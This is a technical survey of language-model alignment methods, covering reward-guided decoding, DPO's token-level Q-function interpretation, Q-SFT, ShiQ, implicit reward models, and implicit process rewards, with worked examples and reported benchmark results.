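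An ordinary reward model cannot replace a network trained on prefixes, because it has learned to score complete responses. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *TreeBoN* that a reward model's scores for responses that were one-third complete correlated little with its scores for the finished responses. They guide their search with a preference-trained model instead.

Q♯ addresses unfamiliar prefixes by collecting more training data on the prefixes that guidance produces. After a first round of training, the guided model writes the beginning of each new response and the reference model finishes it. The final reward is still a correct sample for estimating Q*, because Q* depends only on how the reference model continues. The second round raised validation accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH. Further rounds brought no major improvement.

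Even perfect values would not prevent over-optimization, because the exact rule also exploits flaws in a proxy reward. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL divergences below 10 because policies show clear signs of overfitting above that. Han and colleagues saw over-optimization when they rewarded concise summaries. PPO got a higher reward than guidance, but GPT-4 preferred the guided summaries 56% of the time.

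Results can be poor at high divergence even when the reward is sound. As Zhou and colleagues reduced β on GSM8K, guidance by averages drifted far from the reference model and eventually became less accurate than no guidance. The reward was the correctness of the answer, so the failure came from the guidance rule or the learned values.

The main practical defense is to weaken the guidance, which developers can do at any time without retraining. Han and colleagues changed the average length of replies smoothly by adjusting a single weight. But someone still has to notice that the text has become worse while its score has improved.

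### Values from a pair of small models

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning obtain the addition from two small language models, one before training and one after. They generate text with the logits

large model's logits + log π_small,trained − log π_small,original.

If KL-regularized training brought the small model to its optimum, then by the exact rule, its log-probabilities after training minus those before training equal (Q* − V*)/β. Adding this difference to the large model's logits therefore applies the small model's learned values to the large model. Generation requires no separate value network or reward function, and each small model covers the whole vocabulary in one pass. All three models need to share a vocabulary.

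These values describe how the small model would continue, so they can be wrong for a larger one. Suppose a solution to a difficult problem can begin with an equation or a guess. A small model might fail 98% of the time either way, so its training would not favor either opening. A large model might succeed 60% of the time after the equation and 5% after the guess. For small β, the exact rule would favor the equation by a factor of about 12, but adding the small models' values would not change the large model's preference between the two.

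Values can nonetheless transfer well between models that continue text in similar ways. Mudgal and colleagues used a scorer trained for one PaLM 2 model to guide two larger ones without retraining it. Block-wise guidance performed about as well as best-of-K.

*PREADD* (2023) uses a similar difference between two sets of log-probabilities, but both come from the same model, once with an added instruction and once without. Scaling the difference strengthens or weakens the instruction's influence. But for a pair of trained and untrained models, doubling the difference is not the same as halving β, because the soft values depend on β. In the example with A and B, doubling the difference obtained at β = 1 would raise the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.84, while the exact probability at β = 0.5 is 0.91.

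## Preference-trained language models as Q-functions, 2023 to 2025

Proxy tuning treats the difference between two models' log-probabilities as a set of learned values. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same difference in training, so developers can improve a model directly from preference data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### DPO with the whole response as one action

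Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the solution to the KL-regularized objective, with a complete response y as the action:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt x, so it is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

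The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. DPO therefore minimizes

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

where y_w is the response that the annotator chose and y_l the one they rejected. This is the usual loss for a reward model, with a log-ratio in place of the score. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the response's *implicit reward*.

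Suppose β = 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, so the model predicts that the chosen response wins with probability 0.53. To predict 0.88, the ratio of trained to original probability would have to be e²⁰, or about 500 million, times larger for the chosen response than for the rejected one. A small β therefore allows preference training to change the model's probabilities by very large factors.

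Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The step's size is proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ranking, so pairs it already ranks correctly have little effect. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

In a test on movie reviews with a known reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

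### The same loss, token by token

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO again within the token-level process. With a KL penalty, the soft Bellman equation is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′),

and inverting it gives r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′) − β log π_ref(a|s). For a soft-optimal policy, Q(s,a) is also equal to V(s) + β log π(a|s). Substituting this and adding up the rewards along a response cancels every value except the first, since the value of finished text is zero:

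Σ r(s_t,a_t) = V(s₀) + Σ β log( π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ).

Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so V(s₀) cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, just as Z(x) did. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, which makes the loss identical to the original one. The second derivation leaves training unchanged, but it gives each token's log-ratio a meaning:

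β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the token's reward plus the change in soft value that it brings about. This quantity is the token's *advantage*.

Rafailov and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. This result needs no discount factor here because generated text never returns to an earlier state. They conclude from it that every language model, like any full-support policy, is an optimal soft Q-function for some reward, but warn that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

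By Theorem 1, every class of rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping contains a reward of the form β log π(a|s) − β log π_ref(a|s). DPO can therefore represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows.

Rafailov and colleagues also point out that the logits have a free parameter in each state, a constant that can be added to all of them. DPO cannot set this constant because its loss contains only log-probabilities, which the constant does not affect. For example, adding 5 to every logit after some prefix would leave the loss unchanged. DPO thus trains a model's advantages, and nothing in the preference data pushes the level of its logits toward that of any particular Q-function.

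### What a token's log-ratio measures

Suppose the reference model is the two-token model from earlier, β = 1, and the reward is 2 for the response AB and 0 for the other three responses. With unlimited preference data, DPO would reach the following policy.

| Token | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token A | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| First token B | 0.20 | 0.06 | −1.27 |
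| A after A | 0.50 | 0.12 | −1.43 |
| B after A | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| A after B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B after B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The log-ratios for AB add up to 0.73, and those for each of the other responses add up to −1.27, which reproduces the difference of 2. If a response starts with B, the whole −1.27 comes from the first token, because the response can no longer become AB, and the second token adds 0.

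These log-ratios depend only on the rewards of complete responses. If starting with A earned 1, B after A earned another 1, and A after A lost 1, the totals and the table would be the same. Ideal preference data therefore determine every token's log-ratio but not its reward. Here, *credit assignment*, or working out which actions were responsible for an outcome, means blaming a token to the extent that it worsens the response's prospects.

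### The altered salary

Real preference data are limited, so whether DPO assigns credit well is an empirical question. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries. In one post, a job applicant asked whether to negotiate a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, and colored each token by its implicit reward. The model gave low rewards to the altered tokens and similar rewards to the rest in both versions. The second error received a low reward even with the first already in the context. An appendix adds two similar cases, in which the false details, a "busted knee" and an iPhone, also received low rewards.

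These examples show that the implicit reward can be concentrated on a few tokens even though annotators compared only complete summaries. They are weaker evidence that the model learned from those comparisons which tokens were at fault, because training might just have made it more confident. If training had the same effect as halving the temperature, a token with a probability of 0.001, where one alternative has nearly all the rest, would get a log-ratio of about −6.9, while the alternative's log-ratio would be near zero. A salary of $250,000 is an improbable continuation of that post, so a more confident model would give it a lower probability regardless of what the annotators preferred.

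A more informative test would also insert words that are improbable but accurate, and check whether their rewards fall as far as those of inaccurate words. It would need many summaries, human labels for the faulty tokens and a numerical score. Rafailov and colleagues call their observations qualitative and ask for a larger study.

### Searching for likely responses

The token-level equations also suggest that the model's probabilities can guide search. Suppose a program looks for the next K tokens that maximize the sum of r + β log π_ref over those tokens, plus the soft value of the state they lead to. By the same cancellation, this total equals β times the log-probability of the K tokens under the soft-optimal policy, plus a constant for the starting state. If DPO has found that policy, the program can account for later reward by ranking partial texts by probability, without a separately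 trained value function.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with *beam search*, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step. They used models trained with three values of β, and GPT-4 compared the summaries of 256 held-out posts with the ones annotators had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, although GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. One summary from a 20-beam search reached its natural end and then began copying the original post.

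They interpret the decline as over-optimization of the learned reward. A summarizer trained with PPO behaved similarly. Its summaries improved with two beams but got longer and worse with more. The equality holds only for the optimal policy of the learned reward, and a thorough search will find texts where either the policy or the reward is wrong. Beam search might also have improved the reference model's summaries, which would be another explanation for the initial gain. Running beam search on that model would distinguish the two explanations.

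### Why preferred answers become less likely

Developers had noticed that the probability of chosen responses often falls during DPO training, which seems to defeat the purpose. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an identity. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the implicit reward is

E_ref[ β log(π/π_ref) ] = −β KL(π_ref‖π).

It is zero at the start, when the two models are the same, and negative once they differ. In the two-token example, it falls to −0.47.

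The identity applies to the reference model's typical responses. Before DPO, developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference model, which makes its typical responses resemble the chosen ones. To the extent that they do, the average log-ratio of the chosen responses has to fall. In the experiment, when the model was fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both declined, while the gap between them widened. Without fine-tuning, the implicit rewards showed little trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

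The loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.01, and training reduces the chosen one to 0.005 and the rejected one to 0.0005. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The lost 0.0145 of probability goes to other responses, which the annotators may never have seen and which may be better than both or much worse. When the researchers skipped fine-tuning, the model answered two of three sample English posts in Chinese characters. So a high implicit reward for chosen responses does not guarantee usable text.

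### Supplying values for each step

Comparisons of complete responses provide only indirect evidence about individual steps. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, supply that evidence directly. They treat each step of a worked solution as an action and minimize

½ ( β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − [ r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s) ] )².

This trains the log-ratio to equal the advantage, as it should under the token-level derivation. The values come from either a tree search, which tries many continuations of each partial solution and checks the final answers, or a separate value network.

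Three rounds of training, with 10,000 problems each, raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 74.6% to 80.6% on GSM8K and from 22.5% to 26.5% on MATH. However, the tree search averages the rewards it finds, while the equation requires soft values. The trained log-ratios therefore only approximate advantages, for the same reason that guidance by average values differs from the exact rule.

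### Q-SFT: probabilities as values

Reinforcement learning with a stated reward can also make a language model's outputs represent Q-values. In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) wanted to apply Q-learning to tasks with many turns, such as dialogue, using only recorded data. Earlier methods added a randomly initialized output layer for Q-values, which didn't use the probabilities the model had learned in pretraining. They also fitted Q-values to targets that moved as the network changed, which can make training unstable.

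Q-SFT stores the values in the model's token probabilities instead. It relies on a property of weighted next-token training. Suppose an action appears in the data with probability π_data(a|s), and the training loss gives its log-probability a weight w between 0 and 1, with the remaining weight going to other actions. The trained probability is then roughly w × π_data(a|s). Q-SFT sets the weight to an estimate of the action's value,

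w = r + γ max p(a′|s′)/π_data(a′|s′),

and maximizes

w log p(a|s) + (1 − w) × (average of log p over all other actions).

Dividing p by π_data inside the maximum recovers the value of the next action. The method assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. For actions whose value is not negligible, Hong and colleagues state the bounds

π_data(a|s) Q*(s,a) ≤ p(a|s) ≤ Q*(s,a),

where Q* is the ordinary optimal Q-function, without an entropy bonus.

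These bounds can be very wide. Suppose token A makes up 20% of the data and has a value of 0.9, while token C makes up 80% and has a value of 0.5. With a large vocabulary, the trained probabilities are about 0.18 for A and 0.40 for C, so the worse token gets the higher estimate. Q-SFT then generates text by sampling tokens in proportion to π_data(a|s) exp(c × p(a|s)), where c is a weight set by the developer. At c = 1, which Hong and colleagues used for most of their language tasks, A's probability is 0.17, less than its share of the data. With the true values in place of p, it would be 0.27.

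Rare tokens cause a different problem. In this example, the leftover weight of 0.42 is spread over 50,000 tokens, so each has a probability of about 0.0000084. If a token's probability in the data is 0.000001, its ratio p/π_data is more than 8, although no value can exceed 1. The upper bound therefore needs a further assumption that rules out such tokens.

Q-SFT nonetheless performed well in experiments with the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 medium. The table gives average scores over 100 trials. The earlier Q-learning method is ILQL for the three games and ArCHer for WebShop, a simulated online store.

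| Task | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuning | Earlier Q-learning method | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −4.96 | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −13.2 | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| WebShop | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Q-SFT succeeded more often than both fine-tuning and ILQL on all six kinds of household task in a simulator. It succeeded in 19% of trials on "clean" tasks and 18% on "cool" tasks, while fine-tuning never succeeded on either.

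The chess and Wordle models started from random weights, so their results cannot show that preserving pretrained knowledge helps. Twenty Questions with a tenth of the data provides better evidence, because Q-SFT's lead over ILQL was much larger there with bigger pretrained models.

### ShiQ: making logits into Q-values

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, criticize Q-SFT because its theory does not guarantee the optimal policy even under ideal conditions. Their own method works with logits and keeps the KL-regularized objective throughout. They begin with the obvious approach, which is to treat the logits as q and minimize the squared error in the soft Bellman equation:

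( r(s,a) + β log Σ π_ref(a′|s′) exp(q(s′,a′)/β) − q(s,a) )².

In theory, this leads to the optimal policy if the data cover every response the reference model could give. The paper identifies three reasons why it works badly for language models and changes the equation to deal with each one.

The first is that the policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/β), so generating text requires both models. Treating the pretrained logits as q would also give a strange starting policy. With β = 0.1, it would raise every reference probability to the 11th power and rescale. ShiQ avoids this by absorbing β and the reference model into the logits, g = q/β + log π_ref. The plain softmax of g is then the optimal policy, and the equation becomes

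β g(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + β v_g(s′),

where v_g(s) is the log of the sum of exp(g(s,a)) over all tokens.

The second problem is initialization. If the reward is zero everywhere, the reference model is already optimal and training should leave it alone. But with the reference model's own logits, the squared error at each token is

β² ( v_ref(s′) − v_ref(s) )².

Next-token training does not depend on the level of the logits, so v_ref can vary arbitrarily from one prefix to the next. If it rises from 12 to 15, the error at β = 0.1 is 0.09, and the loss pushes the model to change even though its policy is perfect. This is the free parameter that Rafailov and colleagues mention, and here it does practical harm. Clavier and colleagues remove the error with potential-based shaping, which here adds β ( v_ref(s) − v_ref(s′) ) to each token's reward. The equation for the logits ℓ becomes

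β ( ℓ(s,a) − ℓ_ref(s,a) ) = r(s,a) + β ( v_ℓ(s′) − v_ref(s′) ).

When the reward is zero, the reference logits satisfy ShiQ's Bellman equation exactly. At the solution, β times a logit's change from its reference value equals Q*(s,a), the value that exact guided decoding would add. ShiQ therefore trains the model to produce the logits that guidance would otherwise compute during generation.

The third problem is that most rewards arrive at the end of a response. An equation that links each token only to the next one passes information back by one token per update, so a 200-token response could need 200 updates before the first token learns anything. ShiQ adds up the equation from each position t to the end, as in path consistency learning. For a reward R on the complete response, its loss is the sum over t of

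( R − β log( π(rest of y)/π_ref(rest of y) ) − β ( v_ℓ(s_t) − v_ref(s_t) ) )²,

where "rest of y" means the response from token t onward. The loss needs one scored response at a time, from any source, whereas DPO needs pairs.

In the two-token example, every response must give the same value of v_ℓ − v_ref in the equation for the first position. AB gives 2 − 0.73 = 1.27, and the others give 0 + 1.27. This number is log Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum over all responses that DPO had to cancel. In a perfectly trained ShiQ model, one can compute log Z(x) from the first-token logits of the trained and reference models. The loss thus trains the levels of the logits to contain information that the log-probabilities leave out.

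### How well the repairs work

Clavier and colleagues first tested ShiQ on toy problems. In a 5-by-5 grid with a reward of 4 partway and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ consistently collected both. The other two methods had less information. DPO was trained only on which path was better, and CoPG, which learns from pairs of scored responses, was trained only on the total reward for each path. With a single reward at the goal, all three methods succeeded.

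They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. ShiQ, which does not use pairs of responses, earned about as much reward as CoPG at a similar KL divergence. DPO covered a narrower range of rewards. On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, DPO's reward was similar to ShiQ's, but its divergence from the reference model was much higher. ShiQ did best on a test of calling software functions over several turns, where it could use the reward for each turn, but that test had only 40 held-out examples.

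Without the shaping term, ShiQ started with a higher loss and ended with less reward. Removing the sum over later tokens kept it from passing the final reward back effectively. On single-turn tasks, where the only reward comes at the end, a version that applied the equation only at the first position did as well as full ShiQ, so training on every prefix brought no clear gain. The researchers did not test the first repair separately because of the compute required.

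All these experiments measured how well the trained policies performed, and good performance is weak evidence that the logits had become accurate Q-values. Schulman and colleagues had already noted that Q-learning can choose good actions even when its value estimates are very inaccurate. A direct test would take many unfinished responses, estimate each one's soft value from sampled continuations of the reference model, and compare that estimate with β(v_ℓ − v_ref).

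## How well rewards read from log-probabilities generalize, 2024 to 2026

DPO's derivation shows that an ideally trained policy determines its reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Real training uses a limited number of comparisons, so the derivation does not show how well the log-ratio scores text that the training data did not cover. Researchers have tested this by comparing the log-ratio with an ordinary reward model.

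### Two ways to compute a score

An *explicit reward model* is the ordinary kind. Its added linear layer u turns the hidden state h(x,y), the list of numbers that the network computes from prompt x and response y, into a score:

r(x,y) = u · h(x,y).

An *implicit reward model* is a language model whose score is DPO's implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Both can start from the same language model and minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same comparisons. Their accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%.

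Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on three preference datasets, using three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, neither kind had a clear advantage, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On five other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across all tests on unfamiliar data, the implicit models were 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst. For example, after training on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, both versions of Gemma 2B scored 70.8% on that dataset. On the others, the explicit version averaged 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%.

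The implicit reward also improved the model less when used for further training. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained model write eight new responses to each prompt, used either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO again on those pairs. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

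### How a training step changes each score

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause in the training steps. They calculated how one small training step on a comparison between a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to prompt x changes the score of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄. To keep the formulas readable, they assumed that the hidden states stay fixed and that training changes only the final layer.

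For an explicit model, the change is

Δr(x̄,ȳ) = ηg h(x̄,ȳ) · [h(x,y⁺) − h(x,y⁻)],

where η is the step size and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The other response gains if its hidden state is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Hidden states reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain as well, even if the two share no words.

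An implicit model behaves differently, as one-token responses illustrate. Suppose annotators prefer "Yes" to "No". The final layer has separate weights for each token, and log π(Yes) − log π(No) depends only on the weights for those two tokens. A training step on this pair therefore doesn't change the weights for "Certainly" and "Never", or the difference between their log-probabilities. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens remains exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit model can rank the same pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

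In longer responses, every token of ȳ interacts with every token of y⁺. Each interaction multiplies the alignment of the two hidden states that precede the tokens by a coefficient:

ρ = 1 if the tokens are the same (otherwise 0)
 − probability of ȳ's token in y⁺'s context
 − probability of y⁺'s token in ȳ's context
 + overlap of the two next-token distributions.

The overlap is the product of each token's two probabilities, summed over tokens. Tokens of the rejected response contribute in the same way, but with the opposite sign.

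Suppose two similar contexts both give "agree" a probability of 0.5 and "concur" 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over many tokens. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. If both responses use "agree", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.34. If the chosen response uses "agree" and the other uses "concur", ρ is −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.46. Rewarding "agree" then lowers the score of "concur", because raising the probability of one synonym takes probability from the other.

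### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues produced an extreme form of this effect in a controlled experiment. They trained four small models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models again scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2% because they had learned to prefer paraphrased disagreement to agreement. The hidden states could change during training, so the effect does not depend on the simplifying assumption that they stay fixed.

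The next experiments used ordinary preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat responses or translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
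| General chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Another math dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The largest gap is on the second math dataset, where the implicit models did little better than guessing. The chat results fit the explanation less neatly. The explicit models' lead shrank from 10.6 points to 6.3 with paraphrasing and translation, when it should have grown if wording were the whole problem. Razin and colleagues argue that new responses from the same dataset already differ from the training responses mainly in wording. The training settings may matter too, since Lin and colleagues tuned each kind of model separately on the same chat dataset, UltraFeedback, and found a lead of less than 3 points.

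Implicit models trained on chat were 10 points better at judging math and code, but Razin and colleagues don't explain why. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage is not dependable. On a set of reasoning tests, their implicit version of Gemma 2B led by 12 points after training on one chat dataset, but trailed by 11 after training on UltraFeedback.

### Judging without being able to generate

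Another possible explanation is that an implicit model has to learn a harder task. Raising a response's score means raising its probability, so the model seems to have to learn to write good answers in order to recognize them, and for many problems writing a solution is much harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can recognize correct responses even if it almost never generates them. Suppose we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. Every correct response now scores exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the new model ranks every such pair correctly. But its chance of generating a correct response is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference model's. If the reference model succeeds once in a trillion attempts and δ = β, the new model succeeds fewer than three times in a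 trillion.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is hard in general, but checking one is easy. On new networks, an implicit model with a billion parameters told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. But the implicit model never generated a correct route, even for the networks it had trained on.

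Two smaller differences also don't explain the gap. Explicit models use only the final hidden state, while implicit models also use the earlier ones, and only implicit models subtract a reference model's log-probability. The gap remained when Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on all the hidden states and implicit models without a reference model.

### Step-by-step rewards from final answers

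All these tests scored complete responses. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, which helps locate mistakes. Training one usually requires a label for every step. Sampled continuations can supply these labels, but with ten steps and eight continuations per step, labeling one solution takes 80 extra samples.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost by training an implicit reward model only on whether final answers are correct. They then add up its token log-ratios to score an unfinished solution:

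q_t = Σ β log(π(y_i|s_i)/π_ref(y_i|s_i)), summed over the first t tokens.

The reward for a step is the change in q from its beginning to its end. The justification is an identity:

q_t = β log E_ref[exp(r/β) | first t tokens],

where r is the model's score for the complete response. To prove it, average π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the reference model's continuations. The reference probabilities of the continuations cancel, and π's probabilities for them add up to one, which leaves the same ratio for the unfinished text.

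So q_t is a soft value, like those in exact guided decoding, but its reward is the model's own score r. The identity holds for any two full-support language models, even with random weights. It guarantees that the scores for steps agree with the scores for complete responses, but both can be wrong. If the model assigns wrong scores to continuations unlike its training data, its step scores will also be wrong.

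The training loss can be DPO's, or a cross-entropy loss that needs only one labeled solution at a time:

The binary cross-entropy loss is −[ l log σ(r) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(r)) ], where l is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Yuan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each. They then used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three other models or model versions, rating each solution by its worst step. The chosen solutions were correct 50.4% of the time when the model was trained with DPO and 48.4% when it was trained with cross-entropy. Their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling continuations, reached 47.8% and needed about 39 times as much computation as cross-entropy. Llama's log-probabilities reached 45.8% without this training, which accounts for part of the success of the DPO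 and cross-entropy models.

Training made Llama better at judging solutions but much worse at writing them, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' proof. It solved 45.2% of the test problems before training, but only 25.8% after DPO and 28.6% after cross-entropy.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, a skill that choosing the best of several solutions does not require. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 31.3 out of 100 for EurusPRM, an implicit model. Skywork-PRM-7B, another open process reward model, scored 42.1, and the paper's own model scored 53.0.

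### Keeping the reward model up to date

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses implicit step rewards in reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, rewards each token with its log-ratio and also rewards a correct final answer. After each batch of responses, PRIME retrains the reward model on whether those responses were correct.

The PRIME experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model fine-tuned on worked solutions. After 240 steps, the average score on seven math and coding benchmarks was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with rewards for final answers alone. Each PRIME step took 28% longer, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps.

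The reward model had to be retrained as the policy changed. EurusPRM was trained on 500,000 extra solutions and was highly accurate at first. When Cui and colleagues froze it, its accuracy declined as the policy's responses became less like its training data. Reward models that they kept retraining became more accurate. The best one started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it initially gave every token a reward of zero.

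Another experiment compared using the scores as rewards with using them as values. When they are used as values, the algorithm subtracts the score of the unfinished response from the final reward to judge whether the rest went better than expected. Using them as rewards worked much better. However, with γ = 1, the token rewards from any point onward add up to the score of the complete response minus the score of the unfinished one. The two versions therefore differ only by the score of the complete response, so the comparison is not evidence that crediting individual tokens produced the gain.

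### Training the score of every prefix

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of implicit step scores to a mismatch between training and use. Training adjusts only the total score for a complete response, but process supervision uses the scores of individual steps. If a two-step solution should score 2, the steps could receive 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. Unlimited data would determine how the total is divided among the steps, as with DPO, but training covers only a few solutions per problem. The model may therefore give credit to formatting or to phrases that happen to accompany correct answers.

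Their remedy, *prefix-value learning*, keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every position. It divides q_t by the number of tokens to get an average score v_t, and minimizes

−[ l log σ(v_t − m) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(v_t + m)) ],

averaged over all positions t. The margin m pushes the scores of successful and unsuccessful solutions further apart. Every prefix of a solution receives the label of its final answer, even if the mistake came later. This is a poor verdict on any single step, but it is a fair sample of where the prefix leads. If 30% of the continuations from some prefix succeed, then 30% of the labels for that prefix will be 1, provided that nobody filters the samples.

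Gao and colleagues compared this with Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy method, using the same training data. In the table, "selection" is the percentage of correct answers when the reward model picks among 4, 16 or 64 solutions, averaged over two math benchmarks. The last column shows Q-RM, a strong explicit reward model.

| Model | Selection, final answers only | Selection, every prefix | ProcessBench, final answers only | ProcessBench, every prefix | ProcessBench, Q-RM |
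|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

Selection barely improved for three of the four models, while ProcessBench scores rose by 3 to 14 points. The solutions in the selection test came from the same models as the training data and had the same format, with labeled steps such as "assess" and "verify". ProcessBench solutions have a different format. The two tests therefore differ in both task and text style, and the results do not show how much of the improvement is due to each.

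Better step scores also helped reinforcement learning. Adding them to rewards for final answers raised average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 14.5% to 16.3% for the smaller Qwen model and from 33.5% to 36.3% for the larger one. The Llama models gained half a point or less. On the smallest Llama model, simple retraining of the reward model during reinforcement learning drove the reward model's accuracy toward chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. Gao and colleagues prevented this by adjusting for each problem's difficulty and giving more weight to surprising results, such as a wrong answer to an easy problem.

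Even after this repair, the scores of single tokens are poor predictors of whether a solution succeeds. Gao and colleagues stopped solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens, and let the model finish each version once. Over 2,500 trials, the score of the prefix up to and including the new token predicted success moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The change in score due to the new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because one token rarely decides whether a long solution succeeds and a single continuation is a noisy measure of its effect. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the change as a local training signal, not as an estimate of the token's long-term value.

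## Next-token training recast as inverse reinforcement learning, 2023 to 2026

Training reward models based on log-ratios requires human comparisons or checked answers. Most text comes with neither and only records what people wrote, which is the kind of evidence inverse reinforcement learning uses. Researchers first applied IQ-Learn to text as an alternative to next-token training, and later argued that next-token training is a special case of IQ-Learn.

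### Adding a backspace

Cundy and Ermon (2023) designed *SequenceMatch* to limit compounding errors in generated text. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of choosing a token that no writer would use, its average loss per token rises by only about 0.01, but it generates 256 tokens without such an error just 8% of the time.

SequenceMatch gives the model one extra action, a backspace that deletes the last token. The model can then remove a wrong token that would otherwise stay in the context for good. Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon insert random tokens into the training texts, each followed by a backspace.

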